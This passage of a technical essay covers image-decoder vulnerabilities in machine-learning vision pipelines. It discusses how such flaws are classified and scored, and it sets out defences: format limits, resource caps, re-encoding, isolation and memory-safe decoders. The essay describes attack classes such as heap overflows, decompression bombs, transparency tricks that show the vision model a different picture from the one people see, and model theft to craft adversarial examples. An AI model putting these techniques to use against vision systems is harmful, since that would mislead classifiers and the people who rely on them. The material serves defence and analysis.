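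Using the two attacks in sequence seems more dangerous than using either alone. Someone who gains code execution through a decoder may be able to copy the model, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* notes that stealing a model lets attackers make better adversarial examples. The attacker could then calculate a perturbation, print it, and use it against cameras that run the same model. Fixing the decoder afterwards wouldn't help, because the attacker would no longer need the flaw.

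## How these flaws are classified and rated

When someone reports a decoder flaw, others decide what type it is, whether it gets a CVE number and how serious it is. Operators use those decisions to choose which updates to install first. The existing systems work well for crashes and code execution, but less well for bugs whose only effect is a wrong prediction.

### Weakness, effect, stage and technique

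The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list run by the US research organisation MITRE, assigns a number to each kind of mistake that causes flaws. Thousands of programs may share the same kind of mistake, whereas a CVE number identifies one particular flaw. The palette overflow in OpenCV's BMP reader is an example of CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow.

An old flaw in libjpeg-turbo fits CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. The library used a fast decoding routine whenever more than 128 bytes of input remained. According to libjpeg-turbo's *Prevent overread when decoding malformed JPEG*, an attacker could build a JPEG with a block of more than 430 bytes. With 129 bytes left, the routine could read at least 301 bytes past the end of the input and pick up other data from the heap. No JPEG compressor would produce such a block, so ordinary photographs never triggered the flaw. The developers raised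 the threshold to 512 bytes.

Some flaws need two CWE numbers. OSV's *GHSA-pwv6-vv43-88gr* (2026), on Pillow's incomplete fix for Photoshop files, lists both integer overflow (CWE-190) and out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), because the first causes the second. Other labels are vague or doubtful. OpenCVE's *CVE-2016-1517* (2017) labels one of Stevens and colleagues' OpenCV crashes "improper input validation", which would fit almost any malformed-file flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2016-1516* (2021) labels another of their OpenCV bugs as both double free (releasing the same memory twice) and command injection, but the flaw's description doesn't support the second label.

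Researchers also sort flaws by effect. Stevens and colleagues distinguish wrong predictions or groupings, denial of service, and code execution, and Xiao and colleagues use nearly the same three categories. Neither group has a category for leaked memory, so the libheif overlay flaw, which can mix someone else's data into a picture, doesn't clearly fit either scheme. A flaw's known effect can also change as people learn more about it. The earlier paper listed one bug as a crash, and Li later named the same bug as the way into a server.

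Stevens and colleagues' attack-surface table sorts bugs by the component of the machine learning system they affect. Decoder flaws all belong to feature extraction, the only one of the six components for which the table lists code execution. Most bugs in the other components involve arithmetic. Taking the square root of a negative number, for example, produces NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. During training, this can leave the program running forever without improving the model. The table separates decoder bugs from errors in the model's calculations, but it doesn't distinguish between different decoder bugs.

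*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint project of Microsoft and Harvard, sorts attacks by technique. The last of its 11 deliberate attacks is exploiting software dependencies. The example is a corrupt image that a recognition system misclassifies because of a bug in a dependency, which is almost exactly what happened with Stevens and colleagues' face-detection JPEG. The list counts this kind of attack as a violation of access that can threaten confidentiality and availability as well as integrity. Adversarial perturbations have a separate entry because they threaten only integrity, and the attacker doesn't violate any access rule by sending a picture.

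The list's explanation for this violation is that "a trusted party" misuses its access. That fits the malicious suppliers in the three preceding entries but not a stranger uploading a picture, so the explanation may have been copied from those entries by mistake.

### Where other AI security lists put them

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, provides a taxonomy of attacks. The OECD summarises its classes for predictive AI, which includes image classifiers, as evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. The face-detection JPEG could count as evasion, but a BMP that opens a remote shell fits none of the three. The classes for generative AI include supply-chain attacks, but that term usually means tampering with a component before the victim receives it, and OpenCV's developers introduced the flaw by mistake.

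MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems, lists evading a model and exploiting a public-facing application as separate techniques. The JPEG arguably belongs under both, and the BMP only under the second.

MITRE's *CWE-1039*, the weakness entry for adversarial inputs, covers products that use machine learning to recognise images or sounds and don't properly handle inputs built to make them detect the wrong thing. Read loosely, that definition includes the face-detection JPEG. But MITRE attributes the weakness mainly to poor training data and testing, and states that it doesn't depend on other weaknesses. Most of the suggested remedies, such as adversarial training or combining several models, change the model and wouldn't repair the decoder.

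MITRE also asks anyone considering this CWE number to look first for the original mistake, which here is in the decoder. CWE-436 (Interpretation Conflict) is a closer match because it covers cases where two programs interpret the same input differently.

| Case | Weakness | Effect | Stage with the bug | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV palette overflow | CWE-122 | code execution | feature extraction | exploiting a dependency |
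| libheif overlay flaw | CWE-125 | leaked memory, unpredictable picture | feature extraction | exploiting a dependency |
| Pillow's endless EPS loop | CWE-835, infinite loop | denial of service | feature extraction | exploiting a dependency |
| Face-detection JPEG | CWE-436 | wrong prediction | feature extraction | exploiting a dependency |
| Adversarial pixel noise | CWE-1039 | wrong prediction | none | perturbation |

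### Bugs that only change the answer

When Stevens and colleagues disclosed their seven bugs, they noticed that only the three that allowed code execution or a crash received CVE numbers. The other four affected only predictions or groupings. One of those four, the Malheur bug that let a corrupted archive overwrite other people's data, is an ordinary memory error apart from its effect. The researchers add that many of the bugs without numbers were labelled WONTFIX, which maintainers use for reports they don't plan to act on. They conclude that people misunderstand bugs of this kind.

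Seven bugs are a small sample, and "many" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The researchers count five disclosed vulnerabilities, of which the libarchive and Malheur maintainers patched two and OpenCV's maintainers acknowledged three. Of these five, only the JPEG rendering bug has neither a patch nor a CVE number. If "many" also includes the two precision bugs, it refers to three bugs at most. The paper doesn't report whether anyone requested CVE numbers for these bugs.

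Maintainers also use WONTFIX for bugs that have CVE numbers. *CVE-2016-1516 opencv* (Mariš, 2017) records OpenCV's double free in Red Hat's bug tracker. Red Hat rated the bug low and closed it as WONTFIX, even though Stevens and colleagues had listed code execution as its impact. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, closed a joint report on both OpenCV flaws the same way. That report, *media-libs/opencv* (Sarubbo, 2017), repeated the public descriptions, and another developer replied that only OpenCV 3.0.0 seemed to be affected, a version Gentoo didn't offer.

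There are good arguments against treating an incorrectly decoded image as a security bug. A damaged JPEG has no single correct decoding, and OpenCV's developers can't know whether a program will use the result to sort holiday photographs or to unlock a door. If they rejected every damaged file, people could no longer open some pictures that used to open. Stevens and colleagues themselves ask whether OpenCV should sacrifice speed to handle invalid input that application developers failed to filter out.

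These arguments are weaker for the face-detection JPEG. The researchers describe it as correctly formatted, and if they are right, OpenCV decoded a valid file incorrectly. Even with a damaged file, a decoder can warn the program that part of the picture is missing. Without a warning, the application has no reason to reject the picture, so the missing warning should be fixed whether or not it qualifies for a CVE number.

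It is also unclear who should fix a flaw in a shared library. Stevens and colleagues ask whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive. Both projects eventually released patches, Malheur on 6 March 2016 and libarchive eight weeks later. Only a fix in libarchive could protect the other programs that used its code, but if Malheur's maintainers had left the problem to libarchive, Malheur's users would have had to wait longer.

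A recognition error can get a CVE number if its consequences are clear. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in by face or fingerprint, that let a local attacker pass as someone else with adversarial inputs. The flaw is rated medium severity and filed under CWE-1039. The listing *CWE-1039* showed only three CVE records for this weakness in mid-2026, eight years after MITRE added it.

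*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. The JPEG bug is a fault in ordinary code and occurred in all five of Stevens and colleagues' trials, so this difficulty doesn't explain how the bug was treated.

### The disputed OpenCV reports

Stevens and colleagues write that by 27 January 2016, OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities and would address them in future releases. Xiao and colleagues write that Stevens's group did not find or release any vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers had confirmed, citing OpenCV's public issue 5956, which they consulted in September 2017.

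Xiao and colleagues weren't neutral, since they presented their own OpenCV findings as the confirmed ones, but a report from Debian supports them. Bonaccorso wrote in *opencv* (August 2017) that the people who reported the issues were not helping OpenCV's developers identify them and had not replied to several messages. Bonaccorso added that no version was "really testable", so Debian couldn't establish which versions had the flaw.

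Both papers may be right. A maintainer can acknowledge a report and promise a fix, then fail to find the fault because the report lacks detail. The dates fit this explanation, since the acknowledgement came more than a year and a half before Debian's complaint. If so, the CVE entries rested mainly on the researchers' description.

Later databases list the double free as fixed but disagree about which versions are affected. The official description mentions only OpenCV 3.0.0. GitLab treats every version of the Python package up to 3.3.0.10 as affected, and Debian's *CVE-2016-1516* marks a patched build of 3.2.0 as safe. Debian issued three security updates for the double free on older releases. Debian's *CVE-2016-1517* lists the crash bug as minor and as ignored in one of those releases. These records can help someone choose a version, but they are weak evidence about the original fault, because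 a fix is hard to confirm when others couldn't reproduce the bug.

### What a severity score measures

Most advisories rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

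exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The other four values depend on whether the attacker can work over a network (V), how complex the attack is (K), what privileges it needs (P) and whether a user has to do something (U). If there is no impact, the score is 0.

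The formula is exact, but assessors choose its inputs, so the same flaw can receive different scores. Aqua Security's *CVE-2016-1516* (2017) lists two scores for the OpenCV double free. NVD gave it 8.8, assuming an attack over a network with a high loss of all three properties, while Red Hat gave it 3.3, assuming local access and only a slight loss of availability. Pillow's endless EPS loop also has two scores. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3452* (2026) rates the loss of availability as high, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-58091* (2026) rates it as low.

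| Flaw | Assessor | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV double free | NVD | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| OpenCV double free | Red Hat | 1.41 | 1.83 | 3.3 |
| Pillow EPS loop | OSV | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Pillow EPS loop | Positive Technologies | 1.41 | 3.89 | 5.3 |

A flaw that lets an image file trap a process in a loop can reasonably be rated as either severe or minor. One stuck process stops a small website completely but may have little effect on a service with fifty processes. Whoever scores a flaw in a library has to guess how other people will use the library.

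Another Pillow flaw, CVE-2026-112900, depends even more on the surrounding program. The file's name triggers it, and the EPS picture can be harmless. Pillow passed the name unchecked to Ghostscript, which could interpret it as instructions that led to a second file containing commands. The flaw affected Pillow versions 2.6.0 to 12.3.0 on machines with Ghostscript installed.

The Hacker News reports that Pillow's maintainers call this flaw moderate because an attack works only if the attacker can choose the file's name. GitHub recognised the same condition but gave it less weight, scoring the flaw 9.2 out of 10 in the CVE record. In CVSS 4.0, a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control without a login scores 9.3, and adding a precondition lowers that to 9.2. If GitHub used that version, the condition lowered the score by only 0.1.

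This flaw poses little risk to a website that stores every upload under a random name it generates, but a rating of 9.2 is about right for one that keeps the sender's filename and opens EPS files. Operators need to know which description fits their site, and they can't learn that from either rating.

### Scoring a wrong prediction

An assessor can score a wrong prediction in CVSS by treating it as a loss of integrity, which CVSS defines in terms of the trustworthiness of information. Suppose an attacker sends the face-detection JPEG over a network to a service that needs no login. The exploitability subscore is 3.89, the same as for the EPS loop. The overall score is 7.5 if the assessor rates the loss of integrity as high, 5.3 if they rate it as low, and 0 if they regard a missed face as an ordinary error.

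Version 4.0 also has separate values for harm to other systems, such as a door lock that relies on the face detector. OSV's *GHSA-cfh3-3jmp-rvhc* (2026) gives Pillow's Photoshop overflow a score of 8.9, with high harm to the vulnerable system and none to others. Assuming no harm to other systems is a reasonable default, since Pillow's developers don't know what their users connect it to, but the score then excludes any harm to the door lock.

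Microsoft rates manipulated predictions directly. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an AI supplement to the "bug bar", Microsoft's guide for ranking reported flaws, and Microsoft (2023) later announced three new categories for AI systems. One of them, inference manipulation, covers flaws that change a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. The face-detection JPEG fits this description. But the scheme is for flaws in Microsoft's own products and services, so a bug report to OpenCV wouldn't normally get such a rating.

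In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale modelled on CVSS and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scale rates jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules), so it wouldn't cover an image decoder flaw that hides a face from a vision system.

The *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, a project of the security foundation OWASP, comes closer to measuring the harm. One criterion is the importance of the decision. Starlog explains that a wrong medical classification scores higher than a poor film recommendation. Another criterion rates resistance to evasion, from 0.0 for formally verified robustness to 1.0 for little or no protection. That criterion mostly concerns the model, so a medical classifier with verified robustness could score 0.0 for evasion even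 if its decoder gave it the wrong X-ray.

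## What protects a vision pipeline

A decoder patch that fixes a heap overflow does not stop decompression bombs or transparency attacks. Operators therefore need several defences, each covering attacks that the others miss.

### Fewer formats

The easiest defence is to accept only the formats a service needs, which for most vision systems are JPEG and PNG. The program has to identify the format from the file's content, because an attacker can change the extension. Pillow's `Image.open` function takes a list of permitted formats and tries only the decoders for those formats.

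vuln.today's *python pillow*, a list of published flaws, gives an idea of how much this helps. It has 19 Pillow entries for October 2026. Eight of them require a picture in TIFF, EPS, FlashPix, MSP, MIC, or the simple formats PPM and PGM, so a service that took only JPEG, PNG and GIF would have avoided all eight. But at least three others work through the permitted formats, including the overflow that occurs when Pillow makes a thumbnail of a lossless JPEG.

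Limiting the formats one program accepts doesn't protect other programs on the same machine, so operators should also remove decoders they don't use. Uninstalling Ghostscript closes the PostScript route for every program, and removing the olefile package closes the FlashPix route in Pillow. Hacktron warns that HEIF decoders often come inside other packages and ready-made container images, so operators may have to search for them.

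The cost falls on users. A site that refuses HEIC turns away photographs straight from an iPhone, and a hospital can't do without DICOM.

### Limits on size, memory and time

A cap on the number of pixels lets a library reject most decompression bombs after reading only the header. This works only if the library checks the cap before reserving memory. According to vuln.today, Pillow versions before 13.0.0 reserved memory for the background of an animated PNG while opening the file, before checking the dimensions. In another case, Pillow raised an error for an oversized GIF frame but kept the dimensions, so a program that caught the error and continued using the same image could still run out of memory.

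The operating system can enforce a second limit, on the memory of the whole process, which works even if the library misses a check. The 12-megapixel dog photograph needs 36 MB as pixels and another 144 MB as 32-bit floating-point numbers. A 1 GB limit leaves plenty of room for it but stops a bomb that needs 7.5 GB. Similarly, a time limit ends an endless loop whatever its cause. The service should also set aside any file that kills a process.

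Limits can trigger other bugs. Before version 13.0.0, Pillow could free the same memory twice if one particular allocation failed during resizing, and a tight memory limit makes such failures more likely. Limits also fail to stop small files that corrupt memory. Intruder reports that the mask overflow in libheif needed a picture only 64 pixels wide and worked with the library's default security limits in place.

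### Checking with a second decoder

Opening each file with another library first is a weak test. Stevens and colleagues' render check let through 7 of the 3,197 files that crashed OpenCV, and an attacker can run the same check before sending a file.

Even within one program, two parsers can interpret the same file differently. A TIFF file records the number of bits per sample in a tag, and a malformed file may contain that tag twice. Pillow and LibTIFF could both accept such a file but interpret the duplicate tags differently, which made Pillow read past the end of a buffer and copy the neighbouring data into the image.

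Comparing the pixels from two decoders is a much better test than comparing whether they accept the file. It would catch the JPEG that hid a face from OpenCV, unless the second decoder had the same bug, but it would miss AlphaDog's hidden pictures if both decoders discarded the transparency values.

Comparing the output of two decoders roughly doubles the decoding work and exposes a second decoder to every hostile file. It also raises false alarms. If one harmless picture in a thousand produces a difference above the tolerance, a site with a million uploads a day must examine about a thousand harmless pictures a day. That may be acceptable for identity documents, but probably not for holiday photographs.

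### One clean copy for people and the model

A service can avoid most disagreements between decoders by decoding each upload once and using the result everywhere. A converter applies the orientation tag, converts the colours to a standard profile, blends transparent areas with white and keeps a single frame. It then saves the pixels as a PNG without transparency or metadata.

Let D be this decoding and flattening step, E the PNG encoder, and q = E(D(b)) the new file. If the reviewer's browser uses decoder D₁ and the model's software uses D₂, then

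D₁(q) = D₂(q) = D(b)

The decoders D₁ and D₂ might produce different pictures from the original file b, but neither opens it. Both open the plain PNG instead, and they produce the same picture from it unless one has a bug in handling ordinary PNGs.

The public website has to use the copy as well. If it published the original, visitors could see a picture that neither the moderator nor the model had checked.

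An image-scaling attack survives this treatment because the model's software still shrinks the PNG. The service can prevent the attack by using a scaling method that averages all the pixels, or by showing reviewers the shrunken image.

The re-encoded copy takes up more space. A 3-megabyte JPEG could easily become a 20-megabyte PNG. Saving the copy as a JPEG takes less space, but different decoders may then return slightly different pixels. Re-encoding also removes the copyright notes in photographers' metadata and turns a white logo on a transparent background into a white rectangle. The original is worth keeping for a while, in storage where no program decodes it automatically, so that investigators can examine it after an attack.

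### Re-encoding moves the risk

A program that makes a clean copy of a hostile file has to open it first, so that program becomes the target. The cleaning itself can be the dangerous step, as it was with CVE-2026-112393, the overflow from 2013 in Pillow. The overflow occurred when a program saved a compressed TIFF to memory, which The Hacker News calls a common pattern for services that re-encode an upload and return it. Servers that only opened images were safe from this flaw.

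According to vuln.today, the attack depended on tags or a colour profile that Pillow carried over into the new TIFF. A converter that copies only the pixels and saves them as a PNG would have avoided the attack, because it never runs the code that writes this metadata to a TIFF.

Other encoders have had flaws. Pillow's *11.3.0 (2025-07-01)* (2025) describes a heap overflow that could occur when saving large pictures as compressed DDS, a format for game textures. The developers had introduced the bug one version earlier, when they added support for saving compressed DDS. A different bug could copy neighbouring memory into a re-encoded TIFF, which the service might then return to the attacker. The Next.js flaw that The Hacker News reported in August 2026 affected sites that had switched on AVIF optimisation, which re-encodes pictures.

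Re-encoding images protects well against decoder disagreement but poorly against memory corruption. A service that re-encodes images therefore has to run the converter where an attacker who takes it over can do little damage.

### Isolation

An isolated converter runs in its own process, without access to the network, passwords or other people's files. It receives one upload and returns an array of pixels. If an attacker takes over the process with a crafted file, they can do little more than choose the pixels it returns, which anyone can do by uploading an ordinary picture.

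Linux desktops already use this design. GNOME (2025), the project behind a widely used one, describes glycin, an image loader that combines isolation with the programming language Rust. GNOME's older image-loading library gained an option to use glycin internally, so existing applications could benefit without code changes.

According to glycin's documentation, the main program streams the file to the decoder through a socket, so the decoder doesn't need network access even for a picture from the web. The decoder returns the pixels in a block of shared memory, which glycin seals before passing it on. SVG files can refer to other images, so in some configurations glycin gives the decoder access to the folder that contains the file. A service that accepts uploads from strangers has little reason to allow this.

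Isolation has to come from outside the decoder. Upload2Shell, the attack that Yibelo published, could switch off Ghostscript's restricted mode because Ghostscript kept the data that enforced that mode in its own memory. The operating system keeps its rules where a decoder can't normally write to them.

The overhead depends on the design. glycin-ng, a rival project, reports an installed size of about 37 MiB for glycin and about 4 MiB for itself. glycin-ng avoids the overhead of separate processes by decoding in a restricted thread inside the application. But threads share memory, so an overflow in the decoder could still corrupt the application's data, and the restrictions mainly limit what the attacker can do after that.

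If starting a process takes 20 milliseconds, starting a new one for each of a million daily uploads would take about five and a half extra hours of processor time a day, spread across the service's machines. Reusing one process for many files saves most of that time, but an attacker who takes it over can read or alter every later upload it handles. Hacktron recommends short-lived sandboxes, which seem worth the extra processor time for any service that handles private pictures.

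Some risk remains. A flaw in the operating system may let an attacker escape from the converter, and a flood of bad files can still keep the converters busy. The program that receives the pixel data also has to check that its length equals width × height × 3, because using the converter's reported dimensions unchecked would repeat the mistake that made the decoder vulnerable.

Even so, isolation would probably have stopped the attack on OpenAI's forum at the first step. The image converter didn't need any connection to the login system, which the attack reached next, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026).

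### Memory-safe decoders

Isolation limits the damage from memory corruption, while a memory-safe language prevents most memory corruption from happening. If a decoder written in safe Rust tries to write past the end of a buffer, the program stops with an error and the neighbouring data stays intact.

Browsers have started to replace their decoders for these reasons. *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium* (Shnatsel, 2026) reports that Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, has used a Rust PNG decoder by default since August 2025. Firefox's developers were wary of adding 100,000 lines of C++ to support JPEG XL, according to Mozilla's *Intent to Ship*. They told Google's JPEG XL team that they would ship the format if the team wrote a fast, safe decoder in Rust, and the team did. *JPEG XL Decoding Support using jxl-rs* (Januschka, 2025) proposed the same decoder for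 Chromium.

Speed is no longer a reason to avoid memory-safe decoders for PNG. Shnatsel measured six decoders on 2,848 pictures from an independent collection. The table gives their average speeds in megapixels per second.

| Decoder | Memory-safe | Ryzen 9 7950X | Apple M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| image-png | yes | 410.8 | 387.7 |
| zune-png | yes | 394.6 | 327.6 |
| wuffs-png | yes | 381.4 | 317.5 |
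| spng | no | 298.7 | 209.4 |
| stb_image | no | 240.8 | 228.3 |
| libpng | no | 218.5 | 207.8 |

The Rust decoder image-png was nearly twice as fast as libpng on both machines tested. The figures come from the image-png project, though it has published the test program.

The measurements show that a team needn't give up speed to get memory safety, though memory safety isn't the reason for the speed. Tao's *The Fastest, Safest PNG Decoder in the World* attributes Wuffs's 2021 speed lead over libpng partly to decompressing the whole image at once, which takes more memory. Blend2D has since announced a decoder written in C++, which isn't memory-safe, that it describes as much faster than the others.

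The number of bugs the change prevents is harder to measure, and Mozilla gives no count. The October list of Pillow flaws allows a rough estimate, since 11 of the 19 involve invalid use of memory. A memory-safe Pillow would have prevented most of those or reduced them to ordinary errors. Rust by itself does not prevent the other eight, of which seven are loops or excessive use of memory or processor time and one is the filename that Ghostscript could read as instructions.

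Chrome's new decoder protects a person reviewing images in the browser, but not the server that runs the model. Many vision pipelines load images with OpenCV, which uses libpng by default, or Pillow, much of which is still C code.

A memory-safe decoder can still disagree with other decoders. To get image-png into Chromium, the library's developers had to make it report damaged or misplaced parts of a file the way libpng does. They also fixed a bug that appeared when a PNG arrived in pieces of unusual sizes, and the project now uses fuzzing to check that piece size makes no difference. Neither problem involved memory corruption. Replacing a decoder may even increase disagreement for a while, because the browser and the vision pipeline no longer run the same code. AlphaDog's files are well formed, so the attack would still work even if every decoder in the table read them correctly.

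### Silent errors and prompt updates

The vLLM attack needed a memory address from an error message. A service can prevent such leaks by returning the same error message for every failure and keeping the details in a private log. An unusual number of failures in that log should trigger an alert. A minor drawback is that users don't learn why their picture failed.

Hiding error messages prevents only one kind of leak, however. Tiron read memory addresses from the pixels of a picture that the website had converted and returned without an error. An attacker can also send test files and see which ones the service accepts, as Hacktron did to identify versions of libheif.

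Prompt updates close the flaws that attackers can most easily look up, but it is hard to find every copy of a vulnerable library. TrustList notes that Pillow 13.0.0 also dealt with an overflow in its bundled copy of the OpenJPEG library. Updating the operating system's OpenJPEG doesn't change that copy, and updating Pillow on the host doesn't update existing containers, which the operator has to rebuild. Since version 12.3.0, Pillow has included a machine-readable list of the libraries in its packages, which helps scanners find them.

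Image libraries usually need more than one update. ImageMagick's developers fixed about a hundred flaws in two months of 2026, according to OpenNET. Version 1.22.0 of libheif fixed the flaws from May, but Hacktron recommends 1.23.2 or later. When Pillow's developers corrected the check for the Photoshop overflow, they acknowledged that their first fix had been incomplete.

A newer library can expose an old bug in the software that uses it. The lossless JPEG that overflows Pillow's buffer does so only with version 3 of libjpeg-turbo, because version 2 rejects such files. Updating is still sensible, but this is a reason to keep the converter isolated afterward. Teams should also measure the model's accuracy again, since a new decoder may return slightly different pixels.

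### Why a stronger model doesn't help

Adversarial training adds perturbed pictures to the training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. A robustness certificate goes further and proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label of a given input. For an input x and a limit ε on the change to each value, it guarantees

f(x + r) = f(x) for every r with values between −ε and ε

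In the pipeline, x is the array T(D(b)). The guarantee applies to that array, however the decoder produced it. If the viewer shows a cat but the decoder returns a husky, the certificate guarantees that small changes to the husky image won't change the label "husky".

A robustness certificate would help only if the picture a person sees and the picture the model receives differed by no more than the certificate's bound, ε, as they might after harmless rounding. In the earlier AlphaDog example, a pixel that a person sees at 0.7 reaches the model at 0.1, a difference of 153 levels out of 255, far above the usual ε of 8. A certificate also doesn't help if the decoder crashes before the model runs, or if an attacker overwrites the label afterwards. Adversarial training may do harm, since *SysNoise* found that it made classifiers more sensitive to a change of decoder.

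Writing the decoder in Rust, isolating it and keeping it updated don't stop adversarial pixel noise, because even a perfect decoder passes that noise on to the model unchanged.

### A worked upload service

Suppose a photo-sharing site runs a classifier on every upload and sends doubtful pictures to a human moderator. The site accepts only JPEG and PNG files of up to 20 megabytes, determines each file's type from its contents, and stores it under a random name.

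Each file goes to a new isolated process limited to 1 GB of memory, ten seconds of running time and 50 million pixels. The process flattens the picture onto a white background and returns the width, the height and the raw pixels. A separate program checks the length of the pixel data and saves a plain PNG, which the classifier, the moderator and the public all use.

Suppose an attacker uploads a small JPEG that causes a heap overflow. The file passes the format rule and the limits. An up-to-date decoder stops the attack if the flaw is already public, and a memory-safe decoder might stop it even if the flaw is new. Otherwise the overflow succeeds inside the isolated process, which probably crashes, and the service sets the file aside. At worst, the attacker runs code in that process, without access to the network, passwords or anyone else's pictures, and needs a second flaw, in the operating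 system, to get further.

The next upload is a decompression bomb, a single-colour PNG of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels. At 7 or 8 megabytes, it is within the file size limit. The library then reads the header and rejects the file because 2.5 billion pixels is fifty times the pixel cap. If the library failed to apply the cap, the process would hit its memory limit and end without affecting other uploads.

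A partly rendered JPEG is harder to stop. The decoder damages the area around a face but reports no error, so the format rule, the limits and isolation have no effect. The classifier misses the face, but the moderator and the public get the same damaged picture, so the attacker hasn't published anything the classifier didn't receive. The failure therefore doesn't matter for moderation, but it would if the site used the classifier to find missing people. The site would then need a second, independent decoder to detect the damage.

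The last file is a PNG that displays as a cat and hides a husky behind its transparency values. The isolated process blends it with white, which leaves only the cat, so the classifier labels the same image that visitors see. If a programmer mistakenly discarded the transparency instead of blending it, some users' logos would be ruined, but the attack would still fail because the classifier and visitors would both get the husky.
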